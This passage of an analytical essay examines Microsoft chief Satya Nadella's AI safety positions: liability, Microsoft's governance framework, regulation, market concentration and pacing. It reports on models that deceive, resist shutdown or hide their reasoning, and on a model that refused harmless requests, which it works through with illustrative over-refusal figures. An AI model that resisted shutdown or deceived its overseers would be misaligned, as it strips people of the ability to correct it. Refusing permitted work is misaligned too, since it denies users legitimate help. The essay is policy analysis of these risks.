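One could object that this advice moves the burden from AI makers to their customers, and that giving it suits Microsoft. Microsoft sells Agent 365, a product for managing and governing AI agents. Nadella discussed it in the same Semafor interview where, as Quasim reported, he called for more security outside the model. He also advised companies not to depend on a single model for important outcomes, and Microsoft sells access to thousands of models.

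His reply, already in the essay, was that a company remains responsible for what it deploys, whatever the maker assures it. He is right, because only a hospital knows which patient records its AI can reach and what happens if they leak, so the maker cannot make those decisions for it. But the maker can be responsible too. A hospital cannot retrain a model that has learned to deceive, and ten thousand customers guarding against the same fault will spend far more than the maker would by fixing it. In November he called for a ban on models with unreadable reasoning, which weakened the case that this was only a sales pitch, since the ban would restrict makers, including Microsoft.

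The essay weakens his 2025 argument in one respect. If nobody can trace a model's behavior back to its training, a court will struggle to decide whether its maker or its user was at fault, and liability will deter both less.

Containing failures is also difficult in practice, even for Microsoft and even with ordinary software. In November, a hidden bug, not AI, took down its email service, Outlook, and engineers could at least find the bug. Constantin reported that Nadella told CNBC the company should have tested beforehand and had "bulkheads" to keep the failure from spreading worldwide.

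### What Microsoft has committed itself to

Customers' precautions do nothing about a model that is still in the laboratory. For its own models, Microsoft addresses that stage in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it first issued in February 2025 and revised in February 2026. It grew out of voluntary commitments that Microsoft and fifteen other laboratories made in May 2024. The revised version covers five dangerous abilities:

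- helping someone to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- helping someone to carry out highly disruptive cyberattacks
- doing expert-level work autonomously, including AI research
- undermining human control, so that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model
- manipulating people's behaviour or beliefs on a large scale

Microsoft added the last two in 2026, after the European Union finished a code of practice for general-purpose AI and California and New York passed laws on frontier models. The company was therefore formally tracking loss of control eight months before Nadella's essay. Regulation seems to have influenced that decision more than his change of mind did.

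Microsoft tests a model for signs of advanced general ability during its initial training, after each main stage of training, before release, and then at least every six months. If the results show frontier-level ability, Microsoft assesses the model more deeply and rates it low, medium, high or critical for each danger. A model rated high or critical needs further safeguards until its rating falls to medium or lower. If Microsoft finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it says "we will pause development and deployment" until it can. This commitment is the closest the company's policy comes to Nadella's statement that some AI is not worth pursuing, and unlike his liability argument, it applies before there is a customer.

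For loss of control, though, Microsoft's commitment to pause is still largely empty. The company has defined the four ratings for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. A model rates critical on autonomy, for instance, if it can fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Microsoft has no such definitions for loss of control or manipulation, and says it is still researching how to test for loss of control and what level of risk to accept. Nadella's emergency brake does not fill this gap, because a model that people cannot reliably shut down is one on which the brake has failed.

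Under the framework, the executive officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision to release a model, subject to internal audit and board oversight. Outside experts may run or review the tests, but Microsoft's own experts, who must be independent of the team that built the model, choose when to involve them. A customer following Nadella's October advice would treat these procedures as another assurance from the model's maker.

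The framework is also limited mainly to Microsoft's own models and other laboratories' models that the company substantially retrains. Retraining normally counts as substantial if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. OpenAI accounts for most of Microsoft's AI revenue, but reselling one of its models unchanged does not appear to trigger the framework's tests. Microsoft's general AI rules still apply.

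In his post of 13 September, Nadella announced that Microsoft would publish a separate code of conduct for its MAI models the next day for public consultation. IANS quoted him as saying that the code "underlies" those models, so he presented it both as a description of how Microsoft already builds them and as a draft for discussion. Outsiders can object before Microsoft settles the text, but Microsoft decides which objections to accept.

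## Regulation, the pace of development and the concentration of AI in a few companies

Nadella gave his fullest public account of what he wanted from governments at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, in a conversation with the forum's founder, Klaus Schwab. He called a global approach to regulation "very desirable", because AI raised global challenges that "require global norms and standards". Kelly's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he's 'optimistic' about the future of AI* reports that he thought it would be very hard to contain the technology, enforce any rules or even make progress on some of the core research without such norms and standards.

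The National (2024) went further and reported that Nadella backed a global agency to oversee AI regulation. That idea seems to have come from Schwab, whom Digital Watch's *A Conversation with Satya Nadella and Klaus Schwab* (2024) credits with proposing an international organisation for technology, comparable to the International Energy Agency. Nadella may have had that proposal in mind when he said "very desirable", but he gave the need for common standards as his reason, and countries could adopt those without a new agency.

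He also said he saw a consensus emerging on how to regulate AI. Developers would put large foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT, through "real, rigorous" evaluations and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, ThePrint reported. According to *Microsoft’s CEO on AI and limiting ‘unintended consequences’* (Letzing, 2024), this scrutiny would be internal, and regulation would apply to particular uses of the model, such as in a new medical device.

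Regulators already know how to judge a medical device, so this plan could start quickly. But it leaves oversight of the most general systems to their makers and, like his later argument about liability, does not cover a model still in the laboratory. The ban on models with unreadable reasoning that he called for in November 2026 is a considerable change from 2024, because it would apply to the model itself, regardless of its use.

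Microsoft's best-known remark on regulation came from its president, Brad Smith, rather than from Nadella. Smith told the BBC in October 2026 that AI faced fewer safety rules than a washing machine or a carton of milk. According to Reuters' *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI* (2026), he wanted global safety rules, independent evaluators to vet new developments, an emergency brake, notice to anyone whose system a rogue AI agent had breached, and a legal duty on companies to write incident reports. He thought Britain was well placed to lead because its AI Security Institute already tests the major models before release, under voluntary agreements.

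The milk comparison is fair about inspection but less so about rules, since the European Union, California and New York all had laws on frontier models by then. Smith's interview appeared two days after Nadella published his essay on emergency brakes. The two men wanted similar things, but Nadella addressed companies and asked for industry standards, while Smith wanted at least some of these measures in law.

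### Social permission

At Davos in 2024 Nadella also said that the industry's "license to operate" depended on thinking through safety, trust and equity. By June 2026 he was calling this "social permission" and arguing that it depended on who benefits from AI (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft CEO has a warning about the AI race*). AI needs a lot of electricity, which is scarce, and it disrupts people's work. Voters and local governments can refuse to accept either, and Nadella thinks they will unless they see benefits that reach well beyond the technology companies.

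In an interview with the Wall Street Journal that month, Nadella said AI companies could not tell people that "all white-collar jobs are gone" and that AI "could even be a weapon", and then "use all the power to build data centres", according to Outlook Business. He predicted that the public would not accept a few companies and models "doing all the learning for the world".

A Reuters poll that month had already given some evidence for this. Only 33% of Americans thought the rapid building of data centres was mostly a good thing, and 77% worried that it would raise their electricity bills (Nolan, 2026, *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*). But the worry about bills also raises a difficulty for Nadella. A data centre's costs fall partly on the people who live near it, and a cure for a disease or faster national growth doesn't lower their bills. Broad benefits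 may not be enough unless they reach the people who bear the costs.

In January 2026, again at Davos, Nadella said that for AI not to be a bubble, "it requires that the benefits of this are much more evenly spread". The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026) reports him saying that it would be a telltale sign of a bubble if only technology companies were gaining. If the benefits are not widely shared, investors could lose their money because too few customers find AI useful, or the public could block a profitable industry because the profits go to too few people.

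Nadella was more hopeful about jobs than the executives he criticised. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos he compared AI to the office computers of the 1980s, which created a whole class of "knowledge work", and expected the same to happen again. An essay he wrote that June qualifies this by comparing AI to globalisation, which improved many countries' economic figures while some places lost their industries. New kinds of work may well appear, but they would do little for a clerk who loses a job in a different town.

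Social permission, as a forecast of what people will tolerate, is weak evidence that a product is safe. The public might accept a useful but badly misaligned model because the misalignment would be invisible until it did harm. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the need for warnings. If AI could be used as a weapon, people need to be told, and Nadella himself was warning about AI-assisted cyberattacks by November. The most charitable reading of his June remark is that he objected to companies that describe such dangers and then ask for unlimited resources to continue.

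In September Nadella said of the industry, "I think we are way too self-obsessed", and added that ordinary people want to see AI's benefits. Endicott (2026), in *I think we are way too self-obsessed*, applied this criticism to Microsoft, arguing that its AI leaders talk about science-fiction futures while PC users wonder why their operating system needs a chatbot. The objection is a good one because, on Nadella's own argument, a company does not earn permission by adding features that people did not ask for and do not use.

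### The case against a few dominant models

On 14 June 2026, Nadella published "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable", the essay with the globalisation comparison. He warned of a world in which companies in every sector cede value to "a few models that eat everything they see". He wrote that there was "no societal permission for an AI future that hollows out entire industries". In TechRadar's *'The last thing any of us want'*, he called for a "frontier ecosystem", in which value flows to every industry and country and each organisation owns the AI that learns from its work.

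He called that AI a firm's "token capital", after the tokens, or fragments of text, that models process and customers pay for. *Satya Nadella’s Insights on the Future of Organic Intelligence (OI)* quotes him defining it as the AI capability that a firm "builds and owns", and pairing it with human capital, the knowledge and judgement of the firm's people. The two were supposed to improve each other. Staff would correct the AI, the AI would learn from the corrections, and the staff would then work on harder problems.

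In a post on 12 July titled "The Reverse Information Paradox", he explained how firms might lose this advantage. PPC Land (2026) traced the idea to a 1962 paper by the economist Kenneth Arrow. If an inventor offers a factory a secret way to make cheaper glass, the factory can't judge the secret's value until it hears the secret, and then it no longer needs to pay. The seller therefore risks giving knowledge away. Nadella thought that with AI the buyer runs this risk, because a model does good work for a company only after the company has told it a great deal.

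Customers therefore give the model's maker their knowledge as well as their money. An insurer that uses a model to look for fraud will correct it whenever it misses a suspicious claim, and together those corrections contain much of what the insurer knows about fraud. If the model's maker trains on them, it can sell the same skill to the insurer's competitors or compete with the insurer itself. Nolan reported that Nadella also complained of a double standard, in which the laboratories train freely on the open internet but restrict what their customers may learn from their models.

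How far this is true depends on the contract. A laboratory that may not keep a customer's data or train on it cannot easily gain from the data, although the customer may have trouble checking that the laboratory complies. Nadella proposed that each company keep its data in its own "proprietary learning environments" in the cloud, with software that lets it switch between models. This would protect a company even if it had wrongly trusted a laboratory, but it costs more than a contract and requires people who can run it.

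Nolan pointed out that Microsoft sells exactly this kind of environment and called Nadella "a bit self-serving". Nadella's remarks in *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, published by the newsletter Stratechery, add to that suspicion. He said Microsoft had built its MAI models so that it could license them and customers could keep improving them. He added that Microsoft had "all the OpenAI IP" and so had "effectively two frontiers". This position makes Microsoft itself one of the few companies in which AI is concentrated.

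Microsoft also owns large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, so it stands to lose as an investor some of what it would gain as a platform, which is why Nolan found the argument surprising coming from Microsoft. The timing of the June essay looks opportunistic, because it came seven weeks after Microsoft lost its exclusive licence to OpenAI's models, but Nadella had already said at Davos in January that no single model provider would dominate. Microsoft's interest in the conclusion also doesn't make it false, since customers are better off when they can leave a supplier.

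The same reasoning applies to Microsoft, though. If thousands of companies keep their data, their tuned models and their switching software in Azure, they can stop using any laboratory's models but will find it hard to leave Azure. Such an ecosystem has many model makers but very few cloud providers. Nadella has said that he wants "choice at every layer of the AI stack", which would have to include the cloud.

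### What he objected to in Anthropic's restrictions

Three days after the paradox essay, Nadella complained about Anthropic's model Fable to engineers working on Copilot. CNBC obtained a copy of his remarks, which Tolomia (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Satya Nadella slammed Anthropic's AI model restrictions in a meeting*. He said that Fable refuses "for any random thing" and that he could not remember "a creation tool that was so editorially controlled".

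He was objecting to the model refusing users' requests. In the remarks Tolomia quoted, he did not name a forbidden subject or argue that a model should answer everything. Nor was he talking about Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, or the US government directive that had led Anthropic to withdraw Fable for a time, though both restrictions were then in the news. The directive was somewhat relevant to his complaint, because when Anthropic restored the model on 1 July, it said that its updated safeguards would flag somewhat more harmless requests than before. Anthropic also said that an earlier version of Fable might answer queries on some subjects, including parts of large-scale model development.

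So Nadella was right that Fable refused harmless requests, and Anthropic had admitted it. But such refusals are hard to avoid when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of every million requests are dangerous, and that a filter catches 90 of them but also wrongly stops 1% of the rest. It will refuse about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly 110 for every dangerous one it stops. The refusals will look random to almost everyone who gets one. A better filter would refuse fewer harmless requests, but a developer that wants to catch nearly every dangerous request will usually have to annoy many honest users.

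The comparison with other creation tools also has limits, because a word processor can't find the flaws in a hospital's software and so has no need to refuse anything. Four months later, at DealBook, Nadella described AI-assisted attackers, and an AI model's refusals are one of the few defences against them that work before an attack begins.

He told the same engineers that there could not be "only two companies in the world with token capital" while everybody else rented it. The two complaints are connected, because if customers depend on one or two suppliers, everyone has to follow those suppliers' judgement about what is too dangerous. More suppliers would let customers go elsewhere, but would also let attackers look for the one with the weakest safeguards.

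Open-weight models are often much cheaper than closed ones, and a company can run them without showing its data to anybody. By July 2026 they were catching up with the most capable models, according to Nolan. But once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and a user with modest skills can train the model to stop refusing requests. Wide access to an ordinary office model is a clear gain, but if a model can plan a cyberattack, wide access spreads the danger along with the benefit. Nadella has not said where he would draw the line.

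### Slowing the frontier and speeding its spread

When Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slowdown in September 2026, Nadella responded on 13 September with his post on human control. He welcomed "deliberate pacing", meaning slowing or timing the development of stronger models so that safety work can keep up. He also backed "embedded evaluators", outside assessors who work inside a laboratory with access to its models. They could examine a model during training and internal use, before customers or courts have any power over it.

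In the same post, IANS reported, he wrote that the industry needed to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI" through an ecosystem where both closed and open-source models could thrive. He added that advanced capabilities "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities" and that countries, companies and academia all needed representation. The next day Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its MAI models. The draft bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026).

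Slowing AI development and speeding up AI's spread can be compatible. A drug regulator can take years over a new medicine while the health service hurries to give people the ones already approved. On this reading, Nadella would slow the creation of stronger models and speed up the use of existing ones. This fits well with his December essay on the two frontiers, where he wrote that a firm using an extraordinarily capable but unaligned model for routine work might only add to its insider risk, so for many tasks the weaker model is cheaper and safer.

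Nadella's idea of a "model overhang", from his first blog post, also supports this reading. Users lose little from a delay of some months in frontier development if they have not yet made full use of the models they already have.

The two aims conflict if spreading AI means that many more companies and countries build their own frontier models. Suppose each developer has an independent 5% chance of breaking an agreement to slow down. The chance that all of them keep it is about 74% with six developers and about 5% with sixty. Real developers watch each other, so their decisions are not independent, but a breach is still more likely with more developers, and one breach may be enough to make the rest give up the agreement.

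If a pacing rule binds only the leading laboratories, the makers of open models catch up while the leaders wait, and a capability that the leaders judged unsafe to release could soon be free to download. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover open models once they became equally dangerous, and some of them would not "thrive" as Nadella hoped. Faster adoption will also tend to speed up frontier development unless a rule prevents it, because the laboratories pay for new training partly from what customers spend on existing models.

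His demand for representation is easier to reconcile with pacing. By "controlled" he might mean who makes the decisions, not who owns the models. A few laboratories would then build AI under rules that many countries and institutions had a say in. That would be slow to set up, but it would address the worry that a slowdown leaves today's leading companies in charge. Reuters reported similar suspicions that executives who want a slowdown hope to preserve their firms' lead, head off a wider government backlash or cut spending.

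### The White House accord and Amodei's proposals

Sixteen days after Nadella's post, President Donald Trump hosted a lunch for technology executives and announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Semafor and Politico reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had come up with the idea and circulated a draft (summarised in Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). Trump signed the accord with Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, and Musk for xAI, by then part of SpaceX.

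The accord's four voluntary steps include each company putting robust internal controls in place, having an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and setting up a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quoted the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties or timetable, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

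Nadella attended the lunch, but Microsoft did not sign. Neither did Amazon, whose founder, Jeff Bezos, was also there. Microsoft does not appear to have said publicly why it didn't sign. The reason is very unlikely to be that the accord was only for laboratories, because Nvidia signed. The external auditor would probably have been the largest new obligation for Microsoft, since its own framework lets company experts decide when to bring in outsiders. But that is not evidence that Microsoft declined because of the auditor, and it may have wanted more time to consider a text that Zuckerberg had circulated only days earlier.

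On 6 December Nadella wrote that he was glad of the accord, and of the industry's coordination with the federal government and SI Force, the White House's AI task force. Constantin noted that Microsoft had not signed the accord, which Nadella did not mention in that passage, so his welcome is weak evidence of what he would accept for his own company. Heer (2026), in *Satya Nadella and Marc Benioff, Toadies*, had already accused him of flattering the administration, because his October essay used "super intelligence" four times and never used the word "artificial". The accusation is only partly convincing, because Nadella had written of "superintelligence" on 13 September, before the accord existed, though the absence of "artificial" is harder to explain.

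The December essay also gives his clearest reason for taking pacing seriously. He wrote that researchers do not yet understand how to scale models while keeping them aligned and safe, and that this matters more as models enter fields with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as cybersecurity, cryptography and biology. He called pacing "the right debate to have", a little weaker than his September post, in which he welcomed pacing itself.

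In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined legislation for frontier laboratories that included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. Under the plan, the government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Nadella does not appear to have commented publicly on these proposals. He had already backed embedded evaluators, so he might well support that part, but nothing he has said about pacing commits him to a waiting period or a government veto over training.
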